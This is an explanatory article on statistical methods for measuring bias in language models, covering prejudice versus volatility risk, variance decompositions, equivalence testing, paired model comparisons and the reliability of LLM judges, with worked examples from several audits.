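The simplest way to stop signed scores from cancelling is to take absolute values before averaging. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, did this in a test of how often 24 models refuse requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. They changed one feature of a request, such as the user's nationality or the language, and counted the refusals that appeared ($b$) and disappeared ($c$). Their signed measure of bias is

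$$\frac{b - c}{b + c}$$

An absolute value is usually positive even when a model has no bias, because $b$ and $c$ are rarely exactly equal. If ten decisions change and each is equally likely to go either way, the absolute value averages about 0.25. Martorell and colleagues therefore subtract the value expected by chance.

One comparison switched which of the two parties came from the United States or an ally and which came from China or an ally. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two directions. But on requests that involved a shift of power, the absolute bias of individual models was 0.14 higher than chance would produce. For pairs of neutral countries, the excess was practically zero (−0.004), so the correction for chance seems to work. Language also had large effects in each model, but different models refused more in different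 languages, so these effects largely cancelled in the average.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) instead sets every negative score to zero before averaging, so that a preference for anti-stereotypes cannot offset a preference for stereotypes. This inflates the average, as cutting off negative values does in the noise correction. A model that strongly and consistently favoured anti-stereotypes would score zero, the same as a model with no preference.

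### Separating prejudice from volatility

An auditor who averages only the size of a bias, ignoring its direction, keeps opposite biases from cancelling out but can't tell whether the model leans steadily one way or switches between directions. In *Bias and Volatility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed a method that separates the steady lean from the switching. They first called it the Prejudice-Volatility Framework and later the Bias-Volatility Framework. Their results come from older models such as BERT and GPT-2 and are mainly of historical interest, but the method also applies to newer models.

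Liu and colleagues measured how models link occupations with gender. They took sentence patterns from 10,000 Wikipedia articles, such as "The [occupation] said that", and had each model predict whether a male or female word would follow. They gave more weight to more common patterns. If $p$ is the probability of a male word and the fair value is 0.5, the discrimination in one sentence is $|2p - 1|$. It is 0 when the model gives both genders equal probability and 1 when it gives all the probability to one.

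For each occupation, the total risk is the average discrimination over sentences. The prejudice risk is the discrimination that remains after averaging the probabilities first, and the volatility risk is the difference between the two:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}\,|2p - 1|, \qquad r_{\text{prejudice}} = |2\,\mathbb{E}[p] - 1|, \qquad r_{\text{volatility}} = r_{\text{total}} - r_{\text{prejudice}}$$

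The overall figures for a model average these risks over all occupations.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, one model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the male word in each of three sentences, so its discrimination is always 0.2. The probabilities average 0.6, so the prejudice risk is also 0.2 and the volatility risk is zero. Another model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.65. Its discrimination is 0, 0.3 and 0.3, which also averages 0.2. But its probabilities average 0.5, so the prejudice risk is zero and all the risk is volatility risk. This second model would appear perfectly fair in a test that used only the average probability.

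Volatility risk cannot be negative, because the absolute value is a convex function: a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that, for any convex function $J$, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(s)] \ge J(\mathbb{E}[s])$$

Here $s = 2p - 1$ and $J(s) = |s|$. Values of $s$ with opposite signs cancel only on the right-hand side. For more than two categories, Liu and colleagues compare each category's probability with its fair value and define $J$ as the largest relative excess, which is also convex.

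The two sides are equal whenever the model leans the same way in every sentence, even if the strength of its preference varies. For example, a model that gives the male word a probability of 0.55 in one sentence and 0.95 in another has a volatility risk of zero. Volatility risk therefore measures switches of direction, while a standard deviation also reflects changes in strength, so an auditor who wants to know about both needs both figures.

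Among the 12 models tested, ALBERT had the lowest prejudice risk for gender, at 253 on a scale with a maximum of 1,000. BERT's was 302. But ALBERT's volatility risk was 76 and BERT's was only 3, which brought ALBERT's total to 329 and BERT's to 305, the lowest of all the models. Someone choosing between the two by average direction alone would have picked ALBERT, the model with more discrimination in individual sentences.

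In the results for race, BART had the lowest prejudice risk of the 12 models (297) and the highest volatility risk (121). Volatility made up 29% of its total risk, compared with less than 8% for each of the other models. BART still had the lowest total, which shows that high volatility does not always outweigh low prejudice. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, with strong and extremely consistent bias reflected in a prejudice risk of 931 and a volatility risk of 0.2.

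Most of the volatility came from a small number of occupations, while prejudice risks roughly followed a normal distribution. Leaving out a few occupations could therefore change a model's measured volatility considerably.

### How preference training can lower one risk and raise the other

Companies often train chat models on human judgements of which answers are better. Liu and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 before and after this kind of training. At every size, the trained version had lower prejudice risk and higher volatility risk. Liu and colleagues concluded that the training corrects prejudices without teaching the model genuine gender equality. But the trained versions had also learned from example answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human judgements.

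Part of the rise in volatility may come from how the metric is calculated. Suppose a model gives male words a probability of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.8 in another. Its total risk is 0.4, all of it prejudice. If training lowers both probabilities by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.65, the gap between them stays the same, but the model now leans in opposite directions in the two sentences. Total risk halves to 0.2, made up of 0.1 prejudice and 0.1 volatility. Volatility risk has therefore risen from zero even though the model's probabilities vary no more than before. To find out whether training makes a model less consistent, auditors would also have to compare the standard deviation of its probabilities before and after training.

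More recent models also differ in whether their bias is steady. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre staff. Claude-3.5-haiku changed 10.57% of its judgements after counterfactual edits, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88%. But random variation alone changed none of Claude-3.5-haiku's judgements and 9% of DeepSeek-R1's. Subtracting these rates leaves an effect of 10.57 percentage points for Claude-3.5-haiku and about 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. A company could look for a consistent cause of the changes in Claude-3.5-haiku, but for DeepSeek-R1 it would first have to reduce the random variation.

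### Four sources of variation

Liu and colleagues' framework does not separate random variation from the effect of context. *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (Yang, 2025), a master's thesis by a lead author on *Bias and Volatility*, presents a framework called BDSU that splits the risk into four parts. Bias is the systematic error over all groups, disparity is the variation between groups, sensitivity is the variation between contexts, and uncertainty is random variation. GPF-LiveNews uses "sensitivity" differently, for a score that compares groups within one context.

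Yang derives the parts from the law of total variance, which divides a variance into the variation between categories and the variation within them. If $s$ is a signed score with a fair value of zero, $g$ is the group and $c$ is the context, a standard decomposition of this type is

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[s])^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[s \mid g])}_{\text{disparity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[s \mid g, c] \mid g)]}_{\text{sensitivity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid g, c)]}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

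Suppose two groups have average scores of 0.3 and −0.1. The overall average is 0.1, so the bias part is 0.1², or 0.01. Each group is 0.2 away from that average, so the disparity part is 0.2², or 0.04. If the context moves each group's score up or down by 0.1, and random variation moves it by another 0.2, the context part is 0.01 and the random part is 0.04. The four parts add up to 0.10, and the squared average is only a tenth of that total.

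This decomposition does not isolate the kind of instability that GPF-LiveNews measures. A story that raises both groups' scores by 0.1 adds as much to the sensitivity part as a story that raises one group's score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1, but only the second story changes how differently the model treats the groups. The cross-batch standard deviation reflects that change because each batch average already measures the differences between groups.

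## Why low and stable sensitivity still does not show that a model is fair

Gemini-3-flash-preview has the lowest average in the main GPF-LiveNews study, 0.031, and shares the lowest cross-batch standard deviation, 0.004. Suppose many more batches confirmed both figures, ruling out chance and an unusual choice of stories as explanations. An auditor would then know that the model's answers use similar words for different groups, but not whether the answers are good, whether they should have differed, or whether a few serious differences were averaged out.

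### Equal answers can be equally bad

A model that gives every group the same harmful advice gets a sensitivity score of zero. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score may give "uniformly problematic responses".

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) contains a possible example. Language models rated patients' pain and decided whether to offer opioids, and only the patient's race and sex changed between versions of each case. In 50 of the cases, a clinical expert's reference answer was always to offer the drug at the low dose. Llama 3.2 3B chose the high dose in 93% to 95% of its responses and fully matched the expert in only 5%, with almost no difference between groups. A higher dose may suit some of these patients, so not every mismatch is an error. But an auditor who measured only differences between groups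 would have had no reason to look at the doses.

For each of six other cases, the same model always gave the same pain rating, regardless of the patient's identity or how many times the researchers repeated the prompt. Young and Matthews call this result uninformative because a bias is unlikely to show up in ratings that hardly vary.

### When groups need different answers

Some differences between answers are correct. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice, so the shop may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab. If this story appeared in a live-news test, a model that gave everyone the same general explanation would get a low sensitivity score but leave out what a Muslim user most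 needed to know.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. They built eight new tests, each with 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should not. A model that always answers "no difference" gets every question in the first set wrong and every question in the second set right. Their first measure, DiffAware, is the share of questions in the first set that the model answers correctly. Their second, CtxtAware, is the number of times the model correctly favours a group, divided by that number plus the number of times it favours one when it should not. A model that always favours a group, and picks the right one whenever a difference is warranted, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

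A model can also get a low score if its replies say that identity doesn't matter, as replies from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA often did for the football story in GPF-LiveNews. Such replies are usually sensible for a football match, and they are encouraged by the system prompt, which includes an instruction to explain respectfully when news does not affect a group. But a model that gave the same reply about a cut to disability benefits would still get a low score, even though the reply would be wrong for disabled users.

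Models may default to equal treatment even when they can recognise a relevant difference. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four of the eight tests. They asked each model whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before asking for its decision. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test, including against prompts with worked examples from the same test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often replace the harder judgement with a simple rule of treating everyone the same.

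The evidence for this explanation has limits. The count of 28 uses only DiffAware, a score that also rises when a model favours groups more often in general. The four tests also concern values, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit more Black teachers, so a "wrong" answer may reflect disagreement with the values the test's designers chose. Questions of law or fact give firmer evidence that a model has overlooked a relevant difference.

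### Large effects in a few cells

Averaging over 42 cells can hide a large and persistent difference in one of them. Suppose a model scores 0.028 in 41 cells and 0.24 in the other. Its average is 0.033, the same as GPT-5.2's, but its one high cell is more than two and a half times the highest cell average in GPF-LiveNews. If the pattern repeats with every story, the cross-batch standard deviation is zero, even though the model treats groups differently on the same kind of question every time.

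The highest cell average in the study is 3.5 times the lowest. OpenAI's models have the lowest overall average of the three vendors, 0.041, but they average 0.059 on policy and action prompts, which is higher than the overall average for Google's models, 0.056. A company that uses a model to explain new policies would learn more from the policy figure than from the overall one.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger concentration. In the study, 11 models assigned police calls a priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). The study used 15 pairs of calls, in English and Mandarin, with 30 runs of each version. In the religion and race pairs, one version added a detail such as a hijab or the words "Black man". The gender pairs swapped a man and a woman. Bias is measured as the difference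 between the two versions' average priorities, and the table gives the average size of this difference, ignoring direction.

| Model | Overall | Religion | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.167 | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.078 | 0.203 | near zero | near zero |
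| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

Mistral has the second-lowest overall score of the 11 models, but its religion score is above 0.193, the average for all models. Guey and colleagues conclude that a single bias score per model would hide such differences.

Claude's score comes largely from one call, about a man with a backpack standing near a monument. Adding a detail indicating that he was Muslim lowered the priority by 1.67 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin. Those two results account for about 85% of Claude's total for religion and 55% of its total for all 15 pairs. Claude might have discounted the call because the caller seemed prejudiced, or it might have treated a possible threat as less serious. Guey and colleagues did not compare the added details with neutral additions of similar length, so some of the smaller differences may come from wording, though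 a change of two levels is harder to explain that way.

The choice of calls also strongly affects the average. The average difference was 0.015 in the six scenarios where the caller described violence in progress. It was 0.207 in the other nine, where the right priority was less clear, such as reports of an abandoned bag or a stranger loitering. A test with 14 clear calls and one ambiguous call would have averaged about 0.03 instead of 0.13. A live-news audit that happened to collect only sports stories could produce a low and stable score for the same reason.

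Differences between groups can also vary by language. The overall averages were almost equal, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin. But the gender difference was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the race difference was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. GPF-LiveNews uses only English news, so its scores don't measure how the models treat groups in other languages.

### Differences in tone and explanation

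A model with a low semantic score may still vary its tone. Claude-3.5-sonnet's semantic score of 0.061 is about twice that of Gemini-3-flash-preview, but its sentiment score is lower, at 0.464 compared with 0.538. Across the 16 models with full published figures, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, so a low semantic score is almost no help in predicting the sentiment score.

This does not show that Gemini's tone is unfair, because repeated runs of the same prompt score 0.492 on average. Claude's score is below that noise floor.

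Even a reliable sentiment score would miss some kinds of prejudice. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that even an unbiased sentiment analyser may miss patronising praise, passive-aggressive remarks and dehumanising stories that seem positive on the surface. Congratulating a disabled user on managing to follow the news, for example, would count as positive.

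A model's explanation can also be biased when its answer stays the same. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and added six descriptions of the patient's race and sex to each. They recorded how often the answer changed, how far the explanations differed, and how often an automated judge found evidence of stereotypes. OpenBioLLM's answers changed most often and its explanations differed most, but the judge found evidence of stereotypes most often for GLM. Choosing a model only because its answers are stable would therefore not necessarily minimise stereotyping.

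These rankings are tentative. No clinician checked the judge's decisions, and 1,932 of its 3,128 stereotype flags fell into a broad "Other" category. Also, when the software found no age in the usual place, the description it added before the case gave the patient's age as 45, even if the case was about a newborn. Some changes may therefore reflect a confusing prompt.

### What word counts miss

The TF-IDF score can react more strongly to a harmless repetition than to a reversal of advice. Suppose a model gives every user the same answer of 40 different words, and all words have equal weight. If the model adds "not" to the advice for one user, the cosine distance between that answer and any other is

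$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{40}{41}} \approx 0.012$$

In a bundle of seven identities, only six of the 21 pairs include the altered answer, so the bundle's score is about 0.004, which is below the average noise floor of 0.014.

Now suppose the advice stays the same, but each answer includes the user's own identity label, such as "Buddhist" or "Catholic". Any two answers share 40 of their 41 words, so their distance is

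$$1 - \frac{40}{41} \approx 0.024$$

Every pair has this distance, so the bundle scores 0.024, about seven times as much as the bundle where one user got the opposite advice. Real TF-IDF weights would usually widen the gap, because "not" is common and identity labels are rarer. A vendor could therefore lower a model's score by training it not to repeat the label, without changing its advice.

The check with a sentence encoder gives only partial reassurance. A correlation of 0.82 means that the two scorers share about two-thirds of their variance. That correlation covers bundles with both high and low scores, so the two scorers could still rank the steadiest models, whose averages are close together, quite differently.

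Sentence encoders may also be poor at telling models apart. *RECOM* (2026) tested automatic metrics on open-ended questions from Reddit. Cosine similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers that such encoders produce, clearly separated real answers from random ones but gave five language models almost identical scores. None of the metrics tested was good at making both distinctions. The task was different, because it compared models' answers with human ones, but the result shows that a scorer can detect large differences in meaning and still miss the smaller ones that distinguish models.

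### Leanings that do not reach the answer

A model can avoid stereotyped answers by declining to choose, while its probabilities still favour the stereotype. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports this in Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision and probabilities instead of text. Jev correctly declined to choose 99.5% of the time on the ambiguous questions in BBQ.

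The usual BBQ score is proportional to the error rate, so a model with an error rate of 0.5% scores at most 0.5 out of 100, even if every error follows a stereotype. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore calculated a second score from the probabilities of all the options. This score was higher than the usual score in all 11 categories, by 1.3 points on average.

One question is whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English. Jev gave a probability of 0.64 to declining, 0.36 to the judge and zero to the cook. It declined, so the usual score recorded no bias.

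GPF-LiveNews uses a temperature of 0.2, which could hide a similar leaning in a text model. If the model chose between the same options with its next word, and with the same probabilities, it would choose the judge about 5% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 but 36% at a temperature of 1. An audit at 0.2 could therefore find few stereotypes in a model that often produces them in ordinary conversation.

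Jev's hidden leaning is small, and the other models that return probabilities in the same format showed no such gap on average. Their bias was mostly visible in the answers they chose. Jev's leaning could still matter if a company removed the option to decline. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a separate audit of Jev in which removing that option led to stereotyped choices with an average confidence of 0.79.

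A neutral average can also come from a model that gives the same answer whichever order the sentences are in. In another test, Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it was almost always right in one order and almost never in the other, and its average of 0.503 looked neutral. When the researchers switched off its reasoning step, the average rose to 0.646, a clear tendency to identify the stereotypical sentence. They interpret this as a preference for stereotypes, although the model was asked to recognise stereotypes, not to endorse them.

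### What a claim of no difference requires

Failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that two groups receive equal treatment, because a small or noisy test may miss a large difference. An auditor who wants to show equality first has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If $\hat{d}$ is the measured difference, SE its standard error and $\delta$ the margin, the usual test requires

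$$\hat{d} - t\,\text{SE} > -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{d} + t\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

In large samples $t$ is 1.645, so the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the margin.

Suppose two audits both find that one group gets a loan 2 percentage points more often than another, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. In the first audit, the standard error is 1 point and the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the groups are equivalent within the margin. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter. In the second, the standard error is 6 points and the interval runs from −7.9 to 11.9. The difference is not significant, but the auditor cannot conclude that the groups are equivalent, because the interval extends beyond the margin.

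The minimum detectable difference shows in advance what a test could miss. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, it is about

$$2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $n$ is the number of independent pairs. The factor 2.80 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.

The pain-management audit applied these methods and reached different conclusions for its two main outcomes. In their first study, Young and Matthews gave four models six cases with eight combinations of race and sex. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a 0–10 scale. For strong opioids, the margin was 10 percentage points, but the 95% intervals extended as far as −25 and +20 points, so the study could not exclude differences of about 20 points. Young and Matthews describe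 the opioid result as an absence of evidence.

The small number of cases explains much of this uncertainty. The calculation that put the minimum detectable difference for opioids at only 4 to 14 points treated 30 or 60 pairs of responses as independent, although they came from just six cases. When each case counts as one observation, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, so no difference, however large, could have been significant after correction for seven comparisons. With four news stories, the smallest p-value from the same test is 2/16, or 0.125, so a GPF-LiveNews audit that compared two groups this way could never find a significant difference.

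The second study used 24 combinations of models and settings and added the 50 expert-written cases. On those cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. Some of these results were easy to obtain, because in 9 of the 17 model settings the White male patient was offered an opioid at least 95% of the time, and other patients could hardly be offered one more often.

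The margin also needs a justification that does not depend on the results. Young and Matthews set it at one point, half of a change that matters clinically, but acknowledge that this is generous for comparing groups of patients. They added the equivalence analysis to the first study after a review of their draft, so they chose the margin after seeing the data. The tighter results from the second study make this less of a concern for pain ratings than for opioids.

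A claim of equality also covers only the identity cues and settings tested. Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group higher than that of White men, but the difference depended on which of the researchers' two names for White men was used for comparison. The average difference was 0.133 points relative to Greg Baker but only 0.010 relative to Todd Walsh. GPF-LiveNews has one label for each identity, so it cannot separate a model's reaction to a group from its reaction to a particular word.

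An equivalence test on the sensitivity score would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. For Gemini-3-flash-preview, the upper end of a 90% interval over four stories is about 0.036, so the model would pass with a margin of 0.04. But giving one of seven users the opposite advice might add only 0.004 to a bundle's score. To show that groups receive equal advice, an auditor would need to measure the advice itself, for example how often users in each group are told they qualify for a benefit.

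### The case for a screening tool

Haque and colleagues intend their score for audit triage, which means deciding which answers people should read first. The main study produced about 26,000 answers in 3,718 complete bundles, far more than a small team could read carefully. The 5% of bundles with the highest scores contain about 1,300 answers. The method needs no agreed correct answer, so auditors can apply it to news from the same morning. They can also apply it to models whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

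There is some evidence that the score helps reviewers find answers in which a model treats groups differently. Real identities score higher than random labels, and identity-related news scores higher than sport and weather. Some differences in treatment are appropriate, but that doesn't matter for this purpose because the reviewer judges which ones are.

Haque and colleagues included no human ratings, so they cannot report what share of high-scoring bundles contain harm or how often the screen misses harm in low-scoring ones. Their evaluation card requires human review only for high scores, so reviewers might never see the answers of a model that gave everyone the same bad advice.

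Auditors could estimate the miss rate by also reading a random sample of low-scoring bundles. If they read 100 and found no harmful answers, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the low-scoring bundles contained any. Up to about 100 of the 3,532 bundles outside the top 5% could still contain harmful answers.

According to the evaluation card, the score can support the claim that a model's responses varied more or less during the observed period, with the specified prompts and news, but not that a model is "globally fair, globally biased, or permanently better than another model". By this standard, an auditor may report that Gemini-3-flash-preview's answers varied little between identities over four stories in English, but may not certify the model as fair on that basis.

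Haque and colleagues do not always keep to this distinction. In their appendix, they plot average sensitivity against cross-batch standard deviation and label the corner where both are low "better". In doing so, they assume that smaller differences between answers are always preferable, although they warn in the same paper that some events legitimately affect groups differently.

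## Comparing and ranking models on shared batches

A company choosing between two models needs to know whether the gap between their scores would persist with other news. After four batches, the intervals for single models are usually too wide to tell. A comparison can be much more precise if both models received the same stories, as in GPF-LiveNews, which gave every model the same headline and short description for each story.

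*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses an exam analogy to explain the advantage of comparing models on the same questions. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

### Subtracting scores batch by batch

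In the earlier formula for a batch average, the event effect $e_b$ is the same for every model. It therefore disappears when we subtract one model's score from another's:

$$a_{1,b} - a_{2,b} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (r_{1,b} - r_{2,b}) + (d_{1,b} - d_{2,b}) + (\varepsilon_{1,b} - \varepsilon_{2,b})$$

The models' separate reactions, drift and noise remain. In this invented example, those are small and the event effect is large:

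| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.024 to 0.066 |
| Model D | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.031 to 0.075 |
| D minus C | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.011 |

The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, but the interval for the difference is far from zero. An analyst who treated the two sets of scores as independent would get an interval of −0.015 to 0.031 for the difference and would not detect it.

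The gain comes from the covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x - y) = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(x, y)$$

Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it needs no extra data, but getting it requires each model's score in each batch, not just the two averages.

The batch scores also show where a difference comes from. Here is a second invented pair:

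| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Model F | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| F minus E | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.007 | −0.034 | −0.004 |

Model E is less sensitive than model F on three of the four stories, but it is more sensitive on the last by enough to put its average above model F's. The interval for the difference runs from −0.036 to 0.028, so four batches are too few to tell which model has the lower average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that small gains on most tasks and a few large reversals can produce the same average difference. A company that mostly summarises routine news might reasonably prefer model E, while one that worries about the worst story would prefer model F.

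Haque and colleagues published vendor averages for each batch, which allow a rough test. OpenAI's models had the lowest average in every batch and scored about 0.011 below Anthropic's. The paired interval for that gap is 0.001 to 0.020, while the unpaired interval, −0.003 to 0.025, includes zero. The result is fragile because the values for the fourth batch are approximate, and an error of 0.003 in each could make the paired interval include zero too. One OpenAI model also dropped out after the first batch.

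For Google and OpenAI, pairing widens the interval from (−0.001, 0.031) to (−0.008, 0.037). Their averages tended to move in opposite directions, so the covariance is slightly negative, and the paired calculation has fewer degrees of freedom. Pairing helps only when models respond to the news in similar ways.

### Comparing the stability of two models

The F test from earlier assumes that the two standard deviations come from independent data. When both models received the same batches, the right choice is the Pitman-Morgan test. It uses the sum and the difference of the two models' scores in each batch, $u_b = x_b + y_b$ and $v_b = x_b - y_b$, because their covariance equals the difference between the two variances:

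$$\operatorname{Cov}(u, v) = \operatorname{Var}(x) - \operatorname{Var}(y)$$

If the models are equally stable, $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated. The test therefore calculates their correlation $r$ over $n$ batches and checks whether it differs from zero, using the t distribution with $n - 2$ degrees of freedom:

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

With four batches, the p-value for a correlation $r$ is exactly $1 - |r|$, so significance at the 5% level requires $|r|$ above 0.95. Models E and F have standard deviations of 0.027 and 0.011, a ratio of 2.5. The correlation between the sums and differences of their scores is 0.86, so the p-value is 0.14.

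The test can detect a smaller ratio between the two models' standard deviations when their batch averages are more strongly correlated. If the averages are uncorrelated, one standard deviation must be 6.2 times the other. If the correlation is 0.9, a ratio of 3.0 is enough. With 20 batches, the required ratios fall to 1.6 and 1.2.

Gemini-2.5-flash's standard deviation is about ten times that of the steadiest models in GPF-LiveNews, so the difference would be significant under this test even if their batch scores were uncorrelated. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview and Claude-3.5-sonnet have equal averages, but their standard deviations differ by a factor of four. That difference would be significant only if their batch scores had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. The test also assumes roughly normal data. When extreme scores are common, it produces false positives far too often, and collecting more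 batches does not fix this.

### Ranking many models at once

Ranking models requires many comparisons, and some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

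Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and only three did afterwards. Using a paired analysis had little effect on which differences were significant in this test.

The 16 models for which GPF-LiveNews reports standard deviations form 120 pairs. If all 16 had the same true average, about six pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, a paired comparison over four batches would need a t value of about 17 instead of 3.18, which hardly any real difference would reach.

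Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance. With 16 models and four batches, this test has 45 degrees of freedom instead of three because it pools the leftover variation from all the models. But it assumes that the difference between two models varies across batches by about the same amount for every pair. That may not hold in GPF-LiveNews, where the models' standard deviations range from 0.004 to 0.041. The Friedman test is less sensitive to a few extreme scores because it uses only the models' ranks within each batch.

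The eight models with the lowest averages have similar standard deviations, so pooling is more defensible for them. If we treat all their variation between batches as specific to each model, two averages must differ by roughly 0.007 to be distinguishable, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The eight averages run from 0.031 to 0.043, so we can distinguish the top of the group from the bottom, but not most models with adjacent averages.

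### The model as the thing measured

Educational researchers developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to find out how much of a test result reflects the student and how much reflects the choice of questions or examiners. In a comparison of language models, the model takes the student's place. Batches, prompts and scorers are sources of error because an auditor could have chosen different ones.

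Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to benchmarks where one language model judges the answers of others. Extended to prompts and written for bias monitoring, the error variance of a model's average is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mb}^2}{n_b} + \frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{mk}^2}{n_k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_b\, n_p\, n_k\, n_r}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of batches, $n_p$ the number of prompts per batch, $n_k$ the number of scorers and $n_r$ the number of runs. The variance $\sigma_{mb}^2$ measures how much a batch's effect on the score differs between models, $\sigma_{mp}^2$ measures the same for a prompt, and $\sigma_{mk}^2$ measures how much scorers disagree about particular models. The last term covers everything else, including noise between runs. Effects that all models share do not appear, because they cancel when models are compared.

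The minimum detectable difference between two models is then

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

The 2 is there because both models' averages contain error. Anand advises replacing 1.96 with a value from the t distribution when there are few items. This minimum detectable difference is the threshold for significance. Unlike the one in the pain-management audit, it does not include an allowance for an 80% chance of detection.

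Each term shrinks only when auditors increase the number it is divided by. For example, if a judge gives long answers higher scores and one model writes long answers, that model gets the same advantage on every new question. Adding questions then makes the model's average score more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the model's average over many judges.

Anand measured this with about 350,000 judgements. Nine judge models scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the minimum detectable difference with one judge fell only from 0.63 points with 30 questions to 0.54 with all 80. Across four question sets, each at its usual size, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points.

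Anand then collected 60 improvements from published papers that used this kind of scoring, and the median was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were below the measured floor for that benchmark. Of the 60, between 60% and 73% were below the floors measured for two other benchmarks, but this is an upper bound because most of the papers used benchmarks whose floors Anand had not measured.

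The floors depend on the judges and the scoring method. The panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems, and 0.8 is a common target. With all nine judges, a single judge's reliability could reach at most 0.60 on MT-Bench, however many questions it scored. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench and above 0.8 on the other three sets.

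Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring them, raised the limit to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so this method requires running every comparison in both orders.

A reliable ranking can still be wrong. Human experts had also rated one set of summaries. Using 50 articles and nine judges instead of 10 articles and one judge raised reliability on this set from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised agreement with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

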